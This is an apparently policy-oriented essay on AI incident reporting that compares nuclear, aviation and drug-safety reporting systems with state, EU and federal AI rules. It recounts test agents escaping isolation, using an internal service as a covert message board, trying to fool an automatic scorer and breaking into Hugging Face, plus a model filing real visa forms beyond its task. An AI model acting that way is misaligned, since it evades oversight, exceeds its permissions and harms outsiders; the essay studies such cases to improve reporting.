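The NTSB also relies on a list, but a shorter one. *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* (eCFR, 1988), or 49 CFR 830, requires an aircraft's operator to notify the NTSB immediately of any accident. It defines an accident by measurable results: a death within 30 days, a serious injury (such as one that requires more than 48 hours in hospital), or aircraft damage that would normally need major repair. It also lists damage that doesn't count, including dented skin and damaged tyres.

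The definition of "incident" is much broader, covering any other occurrence that "affects or could affect the safety of operations". Requiring reports of everything it covers would be unworkable, so the NTSB requires immediate notice only of listed incidents, including a fire in flight, a failure of the flight controls, the loss of more than half of the cockpit displays, and an airliner landing on a taxiway.

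Some of the listed incidents are near misses. One is a collision-avoidance alarm that a pilot flying on instruments must follow to avert a substantial risk of hitting another aircraft. Another is an airliner's runway encounter in which a crew must act immediately to avoid a collision. Operators must file a written report within 10 days of an accident, but after a listed incident they file one only if the NTSB asks.

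United's 1974 near miss at Dulles would not be on the NTSB's list even today, because it involved no alarm, damage or injury. Pilots can report events like that voluntarily to the ASRS, and can explain misunderstandings that no instrument recorded. The NTSB's list can stay short partly because the ASRS collects reports of events the list omits.

### Why the lists work

In both industries, regulators approve in detail how the machine should behave before it runs. The NRC licenses each nuclear plant's design and operating limits, and the FAA certifies each type of airliner. Instruments often record departures from those limits, and an inspector can check them. Engineers can easily establish whether a reactor tripped, even if they disagree about how dangerous the trip was.

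The lists still require some judgement. A plant's staff have to decide whether a barrier is "seriously degraded", and the NRC maintains a manual on how to interpret its reporting rules. In April 2024, according to Furstenau, it issued a draft supplement to clarify when a degraded or unanalysed condition requires a call. After four decades of practice, the remaining disputes are confined to a few phrases.

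Frontier AI has no equivalent of the licensed design. Developers find out what a model can do by testing it after training, and the limits on an agent may be a mixture of software controls, written instructions and unwritten assumptions. Legislators who want a checkable reporting trigger have mostly fallen back on harms that are easy to recognise in any industry, such as deaths, injuries and property damage.

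### The AI definitions

Fischer and Presta point out that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report AI agents that break out of their limits. The October 2026 federal guidance is voluntary, so the legal duties come from the states and the European Union.

| Source of the rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident": chiefly death, injury or catastrophe, plus one type of deception by a model | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable public safety agency for the 24-hour notice |
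| New York's RAISE Act, from the start of 2027 | Essentially California's definition | 72 hours | State authorities |
| Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Essentially California's definition | 72 hours | State authorities |
| EU AI Act | A "serious incident": death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office |
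| US federal guidance, October 2026 | A control incident or a control near miss | No legal deadline | NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) |

New York and Illinois use much the same definition as California, whose SB 53 recognises four types of critical safety incident. Two require death or bodily injury, one from a loss of control over a model and the other from someone stealing or tampering with its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A third is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

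The deception clause is the only one that does not require harm. It applies when a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it, and must show that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

### The Hugging Face incident under each definition

GovAI, citing a September 2026 article in the news outlet Mission Local, reports that California officials considered the attack below the state's threshold. They were clearly right on most of the definition, since the agents injured nobody and nothing suggests damage anywhere near $1 billion.

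The deception clause is less clear. The exception for tests might not apply, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not deceit. The agents had used an internal service as a message board and were trying to fool the test's automatic scorer. But a developer could argue that cheating a scorer is different from subverting the developer's monitoring, and that the episode did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

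The same incident would probably not have to be reported in New York or Illinois next year either. Their 72-hour deadline is much stricter than California's 15 days, but it applies only to events that meet the definition. OpenAI made its part in the incident public the day after it discovered the connection with Hugging Face. The breach of Australia's Medicare portal is a better argument for short deadlines, because OpenAI waited a month to tell the government.

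Whether the attack meets the EU definition of a serious incident is disputed. Fischer and Presta cite an argument in the legal publication Lawfare that it may not, because the agents caused no death or injury, disrupted no critical infrastructure, infringed no fundamental right and did no serious harm to property. The European Commission takes a broader view, and its non-binding guidelines treat cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. The AI Office judged OpenAI's notification insufficient and opened an investigation.

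On the wording alone, the narrow reading looks stronger, because everything on the list is a type of harm and breaking into a computer does not necessarily cause any of them. The Commission's reading would be more useful to a regulator because a break-in may be the only warning before something worse. If the EU wants break-ins to be reported, amending the definition would be safer than relying on a guideline that a company can contest.

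The federal guidance covers the attack much more clearly. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a control incident as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator has set. Those measures may define the task or preserve human oversight. An incident counts whether it happens during development, testing or use, even if it affects nobody outside the company. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI.) OpenAI had told its agents to exploit software, but had not told them to leave the test environment and attack another company.

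The same definition arguably covers the agents' unauthorised use of the internet in May. The agencies define a control near miss as an event that fell short of a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The notes that staff saw on 27 June look like at least a near miss, because the guidance also recommends limiting communication between agents to intended channels.

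The guidance also assigns the report to the right organization. The agencies distinguish a control incident, where the AI system is the source, from an ordinary cybersecurity incident, where the affected system is the target. Hugging Face could have reported only a break-in by unknown agents, while OpenAI could have explained what the agents were doing.

### The 20 visa applications

The Anthropic model that filed real visa applications instead of practice ones is a harder case because the filings had almost no effect. The State Department processed none of the forms and, according to Hoefer, said its systems were never compromised.

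The state definitions don't cover this. Nobody was hurt, and nothing in Hoefer's account suggests that the model deceived Anthropic to escape its monitoring. The EU definition doesn't seem to cover it either, unless someone can show that leaving a few forms unprocessed seriously harmed property or infringed a fundamental right.

Hoefer thinks the episode looks much like a control incident under the federal guidance, and that seems correct. Nobody told the model to use the live website, and the task was limited to a practice form even if the instructions never mentioned the real one. The definition from NIST, NSA and CISA includes "implicit" policies, so an unstated limit can count. The agencies also say that control incidents need not involve hacking, and their examples include unauthorised payments and unauthorised contact with outsiders.

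The word "significant" is the definition's weak point. A company could argue that 20 incomplete forms are trivial, or that a model willing to replace a broken practice system with a real one is highly significant, since the next form might transfer money or order medication. Anthropic reported the episode, but a less forthcoming company could easily have justified not reporting it under this definition.

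The agencies use "uninstructed" to exclude actions that an attacker directed, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page that an agent reads. The exclusion makes sense for research, because a hijacked agent and one that breaks its limits unprompted call for different remedies. It makes less sense as a test for whether to report, because staff may not know in the first hours why an agent acted as it did, and finding out could take weeks. Most of the NRC's triggers depend on what the plant did, and the operator explains the cause in the written report. AI rules could likewise require early notice of any serious breach of an agent's limits and leave the cause to be determined later.

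### Harm or behaviour

The state and EU laws rely mainly on harm-based triggers, which apply when someone suffers an injury or loss. The federal guidance uses a behaviour-based trigger, which depends on what the AI system did. Harm-based triggers have advantages. Courts are used to deciding whether someone suffered an injury, companies know roughly what they must report, and officials receive few enough reports to read them all.

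Their disadvantage is that they leave out most warnings. Fischer and Presta conclude that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the bar in the state laws, despite the events of summer 2026. This is especially awkward for California. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks before legislators commit to stricter policies. The reporting duty can't produce much of that evidence if it excludes the most informative events.

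Companies disclosed many of these events even though the narrow definitions didn't require it, but they did so unevenly. Anthropic reported the visa applications to the government on its own initiative, while Google told the public about Gemini's break-ins only after a newspaper asked. A public record that relies on voluntary disclosure will overstate the failures of the more candid companies.

The threshold strongly affects whether trivial reports would bury the important ones, which is the usual objection to behaviour-based triggers. If a hypothetical developer ran a million agent tasks a day and one in 100,000 breached a reportable limit, it would send about 900 reports in three months. ASRS handled more than that in its first three months. If one task in 1,000 counted, there would be 90,000 reports, and nobody would read most of them. Ziosi and colleagues list how to sort incident information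 among the choices that California has to make early, and a looser trigger would make that choice much more urgent.

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, describes the task as balancing missed threats against unnecessary alarms. It also warns that if a definition is too complicated, staff lose time working out whether it applies while an attacker continues to do damage. The debate about narrow and broad definitions tends to overlook this danger. California's deception clause is open to this criticism because it has several conditions.

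One way to limit the number of reports is to reserve the fastest response for a few types of behaviour. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes immediate escalation, before harm is confirmed, when an AI system helps with weapons of mass destruction, when a model's weights are copied out of the developer's control, or when the developer loses control of a model. Other events are assessed for severity and potential spread. The framework records near misses separately if they reveal a risk that other developers or countries may share. This resembles the NRC's division between urgent calls and written reports, and it seems a better way to limit the number of reports than waiting for injuries.

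### Limits that a log can settle

A behaviour-based trigger would be easier to apply if it referred to specific limits instead of "significant" actions. Frontier AI does not have a licensed design, but an agent can have written permissions, and NIST, NSA and CISA already recommend several. Developers should spell out each task's scope and restrictions, confine network access to an approved list where possible, and give agents only the access that their task requires. A legislator could turn recommendations like these into triggers:

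- an agent reaches a network address outside its approved list;
- an agent uses a password or key that nobody issued to it;
- agents exchange messages through a channel that their developer did not provide for that purpose;
- an agent acts on a real outside system when its task was confined to a test copy;
- a monitor or shutdown control fails when staff need it.

Most of these questions could be answered from records of the agents' activity, without debating catastrophic risk. The approved-list trigger would have applied to OpenAI's agents by 26 May, and the message trigger by 27 June. The visa applications would have met the test-copy trigger when the model first submitted a real form, assuming Anthropic noticed. A list like this would miss harms that don't breach permissions, such as a chatbot giving dangerous advice, so it could only supplement the existing definitions.

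The NRC's exceptions would limit the number of reports. A company could keep an attempt that the first barrier blocked in its own records, much as a nuclear plant need not report one failed component when its backup was working. Planned tests could also be exempt, but, as in the nuclear rule, only for what the test plan included. If the plan called for tempting an agent to escape from a sealed practice environment, the developer would not have to report the escape. OpenAI would have had to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, because the test plan did not include it.

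The nuclear approach would be hard to copy, though, because the NRC approves a plant's limits, while AI developers set their own. If every breach of a limit is reportable, a company that gives its agents narrow permissions will report more incidents than one that gives them free use of the internet. The stricter company might then loosen its permissions to improve its record. The agencies' guidance has the same weakness, since it lets developers set their own criteria for incidents and near misses. A regulator would need to set minimum limits that apply to every developer regardless of its own rules, such as no access to outside systems without their owners' consent.

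The nuclear telephone rule contains one other clause that would suit AI. After the first call, a plant must immediately report any information about its behaviour "that is not understood". For AI, this requirement would be more practical as a follow-up to a listed event. It would be hopeless as a separate trigger, because models do much that researchers don't understand. OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July although the leaders responsible did not yet know what the agents' messages meant. Under a rule like the NRC's, OpenAI would already have had to report the messages, and would then have had to tell the regulator that it could not explain them.

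## Counting harms that no single report shows

A plane crash or a reactor trip happens at a known time and place, with somebody operating the machine. Many harms that people attribute to AI have no such starting point. A chatbot may make a lonely user more dependent on it over several months without sending a single message that a reviewer would object to. A bank's software may reject applicants from one ethnic group slightly more often, even though every rejection letter looks ordinary. Fraud at least leaves a loss, and Wei and Heim cite a $25.6 million scam carried out with the help of general-purpose AI. But victims of smaller frauds may never learn whether a person or a machine wrote the message that fooled them.

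Harms like these affect many people, often slightly, and are hard to trace to a particular output. Triggers based on an agent's permissions would miss them.

### Two problems with ChatGPT

In the third week of April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users complained that the new version endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI had withdrawn the update by 29 April. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) suggests that Twitter worked as a crude reporting system. The model's flattery made for funny screenshots, and likes and reposts showed that many users had the same complaint.

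Around the same time, people on Reddit were describing severe mental health crises, including "spiritual delusions" that seemed to have grown out of long conversations with ChatGPT. Many of these cases had been going on for weeks, so the April update could not fully explain them. No single reply could be blamed, and OpenAI had no faulty version to withdraw. Dai and colleagues knew of no comparable public response from OpenAI when they wrote. They accept that this problem was harder to fix, but suspect that the format of the reports also mattered, because individual stories in Reddit threads and magazine features are weak evidence of a pattern.

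A company would have some reason to be cautious about stories of chatbot users developing delusions. People develop delusions without chatbots too, and among hundreds of millions of users, some will do so by coincidence. To find out whether a chatbot makes delusions more common, somebody has to count cases and compare them with a baseline rate.

### Adverse event reporting

Drug regulators have the same difficulty, since patients fall ill for many reasons while taking a medicine. They use adverse event reporting, in which a central body collects reports of bad outcomes that followed the use of a product, whether or not the product caused them. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose a version for AI in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025).

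The American system grew out of disasters, as aviation's did. After Elixir Sulfanilamide, a drug sold without safety tests, killed more than 100 people, Congress passed a law in 1938 requiring evidence of safety before sale. In 1962 it required companies to report adverse reactions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Doctors and patients may report voluntarily, and the FDA does not ask anyone to prove that the product was responsible.

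Gailmard and colleagues propose a hybrid like CSET's. AI developers would have to report a short list of severe events, while users and the businesses that deploy AI could report lesser harms voluntarily. Reports of diffuse harm would therefore be almost entirely voluntary, with the same gaps that CSET found in voluntary reports in healthcare.

Once reports are collected, someone also has to look for patterns across them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau designed its complaint system to settle individual cases. It passes each complaint from the public to the bank concerned, which must respond. Academic researchers have found worrying patterns in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from them. Staff monitoring the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), by contrast, look for problems reported unusually often after a particular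 vaccine. Doctors first noticed heart inflammation after Covid-19 vaccination case by case. Later analysis of VAERS reports helped to show that the added risk fell mainly on younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that an earlier breakdown by age and sex would have identified this group sooner.

In March 2026 the FDA began to replace VAERS and its separate drug database with a single platform, according to CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS*. AI has nothing similar, because its public incident databases contain news stories about too many different systems to show how one model behaves.

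### The proportional reporting ratio

Regulators receive too many reports to read each one closely, so they use statistics to decide where to look. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio, which is the share of one product's reports that concern a given problem, divided by the share of other products' reports that concern the same problem. In *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (2001), Evans, Waller and Davis tested this measure on the UK's database of suspected drug reactions.

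Suppose a regulator has 11,000 reports (an invented figure) about AI models and wants to know whether one model has an unusual association with self-harm.

| | Reports of self-harm | Other reports | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model in question | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |
| All other models | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Self-harm accounts for 40 of the model's 1,000 reports, or 4 per cent, compared with 100 of 10,000, or 1 per cent, for the other models. The ratio of the two shares is 4. If the model had resembled the others, the regulator would have expected about 10 reports of self-harm instead of 40.

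Evans and colleagues treated a result as a signal, meaning a possible hazard worth examining, if it had at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts depart from those expected if there were no association. Here it is about 65, so chance is a very poor explanation.

The number of reports matters as well as the ratio. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017), regulators often look at the lower end of the ratio's confidence interval, which is lower when there are fewer reports. In the example, the lower end of the 95 per cent interval is about 2.8. With 4 self-harm reports out of 100 about the model, the ratio would still be 4, but the lower end would drop to about 1.5.

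Evans and colleagues applied their conditions to 15 newly marketed drugs and found 481 signals over three years. Of these, 70 per cent were known side effects, which suggests that the method can find real ones. Another 13 per cent probably reflected the disease being treated, and 17 per cent needed further evaluation. Users' existing problems could also distort reports about AI. People already in distress may choose a particular chatbot because they find it a good listener, and reports about it would then include more self-harm even if the chatbot did them no harm.

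### What could produce a ratio of 4

Publicity could skew the number of reports. If a newspaper links one model to a suicide, people who had similar experiences with that model may report them, while users of other models do not. The FDA lists publicity among the factors that affect whether people report an event. It also warns that it does not receive a report of every event and sometimes receives duplicates.

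Some victims are also much less likely to report than others. A person with a delusion may see nothing wrong with the chatbot that encourages it, so the report has to come from a relative. A rejected loan applicant doesn't know how the bank treated other applicants, so may not suspect discrimination. If the users of one model are more willing to report self-harm than the users of another, the ratio will rise even if both models cause the same amount of harm.

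The ratio also leaves out how many people use each model. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the model in the example has 50 million users and the others have 100 million between them. That makes 0.8 self-harm reports per million users for the model and 1 per million for the rest. The model has a high ratio but the lower rate, because its users file few reports of any kind. Unrelated reports can also hide a signal. If 3,000 of the model's users filed complaints about billing, self-harm would make up only 40 of its 4,000 reports, or 1 per cent, and the signal would disappear.

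AI models also change while reports are coming in. The April 2025 version of GPT-4o lasted about a week, so a ratio calculated over a year could hide its effects among reports about other versions. The European Medicines Agency suggests watching for sudden changes in the number of reports about a medicine, which might reveal a manufacturing fault or a new kind of use. The same check could catch a bad model update if each report recorded the version and the date.

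The small number of developers creates a further difficulty. The European guideline assumes that the comparison group contains diverse medicines, most of them unconnected with the problem. A database of general-purpose chatbots would cover a few similar products, trained in similar ways. If all of them encouraged emotional dependence equally, the ratio for each would be 1, however great the harm. The method is therefore poor at finding a fault that all the models share, although it is good at finding the worst model.

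For these reasons, a high ratio should only prompt an investigation, which may well find no problem. The FDA spent years investigating reports of suicidal thoughts among people taking a class of diabetes and weight-loss drugs that includes Wegovy. It compared patients on these drugs with patients on other weight-loss treatments, using its Sentinel Initiative, which analyses data from routine medical care. It also reviewed published studies and combined the results of 91 placebo-controlled trials with 107,910 patients, according to Pharmacy Times' *FDA Finds No Increased Suicide Risk With GLP-1 Medications*. The FDA found no increased risk, and in January 2026 it asked the manufacturers to remove the warning about suicidal thoughts from their labels (FDA, 2026).

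An AI regulator with a ratio of 4 would have far less data to consult. Developers hold the conversation logs and usage figures, and Gailmard and colleagues list the lack of such figures among the problems they have not solved. This looks like the biggest gap in the proposal. A reporting system for diffuse harm would need developers to disclose at least how many people use each version of a model, and for what. Developers could also run something like a drug trial by giving two versions to randomly chosen users and comparing their outcomes, although the results would be more credible if outsiders could check them.

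### Who would report

In aviation and nuclear power, most reports come from trained staff. With a chatbot, the people best placed to notice harm are often users and their families, who have no training and may not know that anyone wants to hear from them. Businesses that build on a model may see patterns that its developer can't. For instance, a hospital whose doctors correct an AI note-taking tool could discover that the tool often gets medication schedules wrong. Outside researchers find faults by searching for them.

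Wei and Heim cite pesticide incident reporting as a precedent for tracking harm this widespread. Farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories, hospitals, state governments and several federal agencies all contribute or share information. This seems a closer match for chatbots than aviation or nuclear reporting, though most pesticide poisonings produce symptoms that a doctor can test for.

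Reporting an AI fault is harder than it needs to be. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security organisations and incident databases. Only three allowed anonymous reports. One form had 7 fields and another had 53. Most recorded the model's name but not its version or how the person had accessed it, which developers said they needed to fix anything. A fault in one company's model may well affect its rivals' models, but there was little evidence that developers passed reports on. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that a researcher who wanted to warn a dozen organisations could spend a day or more filling out forms.

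FLARE-AI is an open-source tool for reporting AI faults, designed with advice from 49 experts at 32 organisations. Reporters first state whether the fault has already caused harm, whether somebody could exploit it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Possessing such material can be a crime, so the tool directs those cases to the proper authorities and does not accept them. Other reports have up to 30 fields, six of them compulsory. The reporter then gets a machine-readable file and chooses which developers, security bodies and databases should receive it. When FLARE-AI launched as a demonstration in July 2026, it could deliver reports to only a few organisations.

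FLARE-AI would help most with a fault that a researcher can reproduce, such as a prompt that defeats the safeguards of five different models. It would help less with diffuse harm because it keeps no central store of reports, so nobody could calculate a ratio from it alone. A recipient, or several pooling their files, would have to count the reports and remove duplicates, since the tool makes it easy to send one report to many places.

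New York's RAISE Act will also give members of the public an official channel, but only for critical safety incidents. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a report must include the date of the incident and the reasons it qualifies. A woman whose husband has gradually come to believe that a chatbot is divine could not give a date or explain why the case qualifies.

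*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), a memo from the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, criticises the same law for focusing on the companies that train the largest models. Matias and Zhang point out that anyone can download an open model and run it privately, so the developer may never see what goes wrong. They want incident reporting to cover every business that supplies or deploys a model. They would also judge risk by an agent's autonomy, tools and setting, because the computing power used in training is a poor guide to these.

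A user may know only the name of an app, not which model it runs on. Unless the app's owner identifies the model, reports about one open model will be scattered among hundreds of products, with too few about each to produce a signal. When somebody has modified the model and runs it at home, there may be no business to ask. Matias and Zhang note that the RAISE Act gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting, and they recommend infrastructure that makes reporting easier. FLARE-AI is an early attempt to provide it.

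### How far aviation and nuclear power can help

The aviation and nuclear methods suit cases where investigators can identify which AI system acted and when, such as a break-in to another company's servers or an unauthorised payment. They can also help with a single grave case of a harm spread across many users. If a user dies by suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot, investigators can read the conversation and look for points where a safeguard should have worked. They can't learn from one death whether the chatbot makes suicide more likely among its users.

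Nobody has a full inventory of the harm that AI does, so any estimate of how much of it these methods can capture is a guess. They probably miss most of the harm so far, measured by the number of people affected. They can capture much more of the worst possible harm, because a catastrophic loss of control would probably involve events that a log can record.

Medicine's method can catch some of the remaining harms. It works best when a victim or relative notices that something is wrong but doesn't know the cause, as with the delusions people described on Reddit. Auditing all of a bank's decisions would detect discrimination better than waiting for complaints, because the bank's records include the applicants it accepted. Detecting gradual dependence may require studies that follow the same users for years, since people content with a habit rarely report it.

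## Protecting those who report

Pilots who admit mistakes may have their licences suspended, and companies that do so may face fines and lawsuits. American aviation handles these risks separately: ASRS protects individuals, while the FAA has one programme for airlines that disclose their own violations and another for airline employees. Advocates of AI incident reporting usually cite ASRS, but the other two programmes are a closer precedent because most AI incident reports so far have come from companies.

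### The path of a report through ASRS

A pilot who strays into restricted airspace after mishearing a controller, as Gabriel Accascina did, can report it by filling in a form online or on paper. The form has an identification strip at the top for the pilot's name, address and telephone number and the date of the event. The strip is followed by questions about the aircraft, the weather and the airspace, and a space for the pilot to describe what happened and why.

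NASA stamps the report with the date, and two analysts read it. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers, mechanics and other aviation specialists. They look first for crimes and accidents, because ASRS does not protect people who report these. NASA leaves the reporter's name on such reports and sends those about crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and those about accidents to the NTSB and the FAA.

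The analysts also look for urgent hazards. If several pilots have misheard the same phrase near one airport, ASRS can alert the FAA or whoever else can fix the problem, but it can't order anyone to act. An analyst who needs more detail can telephone the pilot, but only while the strip is still attached to the report.

Once the analysts have no more questions, NASA returns the identification strip to the pilot and keeps no copy. It then de-identifies the report by removing anything that would show who made it or whom it concerns, including the names of people and airlines. It keeps only the month of the event and a six-hour block for the time of day. Analysts combine reports of the same event, label each record so that others can search for it, and add it to a public database, and NASA destroys the original report.

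The best stories also appear in a monthly bulletin called *CALLBACK*. Accascina points out in CircleID that the bulletin and the database are open to every pilot, including those who don't work for an airline.

ASRS has received more than two million reports since 1976, including about 100,000 a year recently. Its analysts can fully study only a minority of them, so the public database contains far fewer reports than ASRS has received. Because reporting is voluntary, the database can show that a problem exists but not how common it is.

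### What the FAA promises

Two protections apply to the pilot's report. The first is a federal regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, which forbids the FAA to use an ASRS report, or information derived from it, in any enforcement action unless it concerns an accident or a criminal offence. The FAA can still punish the pilot if it has other evidence, such as a radar recording or a complaint from the controller.

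The other protection matters when the FAA does have such evidence. Under the FAA's Advisory Circular 00-46, in its 2021 edition, the agency may still record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent and not deliberate;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident, or evidence that the pilot lacks the qualifications or competence to fly;
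- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of aviation law during the previous five years;
- the pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

The returned strip is proof that the pilot filed a report. This protection, which pilots often call immunity, only waives the penalty. The violation can stay on the pilot's record. Pilots may file as many reports as they like. The five-year condition affects only pilots the FAA has already found in violation.

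### Why NASA holds the reports

The FAA had NASA run the Aviation Safety Reporting System because pilots would not report their own mistakes to the agency that could punish them. NASA has no power to enforce aviation rules and, unlike an airline, no commercial interest in what a report contains. It also has aviation expertise, which another neutral body, such as a court, would lack.

The FAA pays for ASRS and has agreed not to ask who filed a report. The system would largely protect reporters even if a future administrator broke that agreement, because NASA has already given the names back. NASA states that it has never revealed a reporter's identity.

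An equivalent for AI would need the same expertise and neutrality. Neither NIST nor Emil Michael's office at the Department of War is as neutral as NASA. An industry exchange such as SAFE, which the Linux Foundation has proposed, could keep names confidential but could not waive government penalties.

### What airlines and their employees get

ASRS is of little use to an airline that discovers it has missed a required inspection on dozens of aircraft. The airline can instead report the problem directly to the FAA, under its own name, through the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program. If the FAA accepts the disclosure, it sends a letter of correction and does not seek a fine.

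The airline has to do much more than a pilot. It must tell the FAA as soon as it finds the violation, and before the FAA learns of it from someone else. The violation must be inadvertent and must not raise doubts about whether the airline is fit to operate. The airline must immediately stop whatever caused the violation and develop a comprehensive fix that satisfies the FAA, with a schedule for carrying it out and a later check that it worked. If the airline doesn't complete the fix, the FAA can reopen the case.

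These conditions work only if the regulator enforces them. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had flown 46 Boeing 737s without required inspections for cracks in the fuselage. According to the FAA, the airline then flew them on another 1,451 flights before inspecting them. Six of the aircraft had cracks. The FAA office that supervised Southwest had accepted the disclosure although the aircraft were still flying. The case became public after FAA inspectors took their concerns to Congress. The FAA proposed a fine of $10.2 million, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million in 2009.

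Airline employees have a third option, the Aviation Safety Action Program. An airline, the FAA and usually a union sign an agreement, and each appoints a member of a committee that reviews employees' reports. If the committee accepts a report, the FAA does not fine the employee or suspend their licence, and the employer generally agrees not to discipline them. The committee can ask for retraining or a change in procedure. It rejects reports that involve crimes, drugs or alcohol, deliberate falsification or intentional disregard for safety.

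This arrangement addresses reporters' fear of what their employer will do. ASRS can reduce that fear only by hiding names. The arrangement is also fragile. American Airlines and its pilots' union let their programme lapse in 2008 because they could not agree on how far it should protect pilots from company discipline.

Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary FAA programmes for aviation workers, including dispatchers, flight attendants, technicians and airport staff. Another programme lets airlines share routine recordings from their aircraft, under a regulation that bars the FAA from using them for enforcement except in cases of criminal or deliberate acts. This may be aviation's closest equivalent to an AI developer sharing its agents' activity logs.

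| Programme | Who reports | Who receives the report | Main protection | What the reporter must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | Individual aviation workers | NASA | The FAA can't use the report, and waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation | File within ten days to qualify for the waiver |
| Voluntary disclosure | Airlines and other regulated companies | The FAA | A letter of correction in place of a fine | Report before the FAA finds out, stop the violation and complete an agreed fix |
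| Aviation Safety Action Program | Employees of a participating airline | A committee of the airline, the FAA and usually a union | No FAA penalty, and usually no discipline by the employer | Report promptly and complete any corrective step the committee requires |

### Was the Hugging Face attack inadvertent?

Much would need to change for the ASRS conditions to fit OpenAI's part in the attack. The word "inadvertent" is the hardest to apply, because it describes the choices of the people responsible. The attack was "uninstructed" in the sense that NIST, NSA and CISA use, which means only that the agents acted without direction. An agent can do that because its operator deliberately took a risk.

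A federal appeals court dealt with a similar problem in 1982, in *Ferguson v. NTSB*. An airline captain had landed a Boeing 737 at the wrong airport in Wyoming and filed an ASRS report. Although the captain hadn't meant to land there, the court refused the waiver. It reasoned that someone who knocks over a cup of coffee by turning suddenly has acted inadvertently, but someone who sets the cup on the edge of a table has not, even if they didn't want it to spill, because they chose where to put it.

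OpenAI switched off some of its models' usual safeguards but isolated the test from the internet. On those facts alone, the agents' first escape in May looks inadvertent, because OpenAI could reasonably have expected the isolation to work. The July attack is harder to excuse. By then OpenAI knew that agents had got online and that its internal service was compromised, yet it resumed the tests without understanding the agents' messages. That looks much more like knowingly taking a risk, though OpenAI could reply that it had taken the compromised service offline and believed the danger was over.

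AI rules could make it easier to decide which incidents qualify for protection by focusing on what the developer knew. A first escape through an unknown flaw would qualify, but a second would not if the developer had already seen the warning signs and resumed the work without finding out what they meant. This would give companies a strong reason to investigate the first escape properly.

### The other conditions

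If AI regulators copied the ban on crimes and accidents directly, it would exclude the July attack. Intentionally gaining access to a computer without authority is a federal crime in the United States. Probably nobody at OpenAI committed it, since nobody seems to have intended the break-in. But a neutral body that followed NASA's practice would have to decide on the day the report arrived whether to send it, with names, to the Department of Justice. A company's lawyers would assume that it would. The AI version would need a narrower exclusion, perhaps one that applied only when a person appeared to have intended the crime.

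Excluding accidents would make more sense. The AI equivalent of an accident is an event that has already harmed an outsider, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. The agents' use of the internet in May and the message board that staff discovered on 27 June would still qualify. Other developers needed reports of these events, and no outsider would have known to ask for them.

Whether a report meets the ten-day deadline depends on when the ten days begin. OpenAI announced its part in the attack a day after discovering it, which is within the deadline. But an internal team noticed around 26 May the first times the agents accessed the internet, and a report of that would have been due in early June.

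Counting a reporting deadline only from the day of discovery would reward companies that don't check. In one incident that Anthropic disclosed in October, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. According to Hoefer, the police criticised a delay of about two months in detecting and reporting the incident. Most of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the false tip. The FAA's phrase "should have known" partly solves this problem for pilots, but it would need a definite meaning for AI companies, such as a maximum time for reviewing the logs of high-risk tests.

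The five-year condition would not work well for AI companies. A pilot may go a whole career without a recorded violation, but a company running huge numbers of agents will probably have several incidents a year. A single finding against the company would remove its protection for the next five years, leaving it with much less reason to report. A better rule would withhold protection when the same failure recurs after the company has promised to fix it.

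The FAA's programme for airlines fits a company better, but parts of it would also be hard to apply. OpenAI could say that it came forward before officials knew who was responsible, although Hugging Face had already contacted law enforcement and published its account. OpenAI would have trouble showing that it stopped the problem at once, because its staff let the run continue on 27 June. The last condition, a fix that satisfies the regulator, requires a regulator that can tell a good fix from a bad one. No US agency approves AI developers' test environments the way the FAA approves an airline's maintenance programme.

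### Who would file the report

The obvious person to report the message board is someone who saw it, such as an engineer on the response team. That engineer might have thought the run should stop and been overruled, or might have agreed to continue and regretted it later. Either account would have been useful to other developers, but a company's official statement is unlikely to include either in full.

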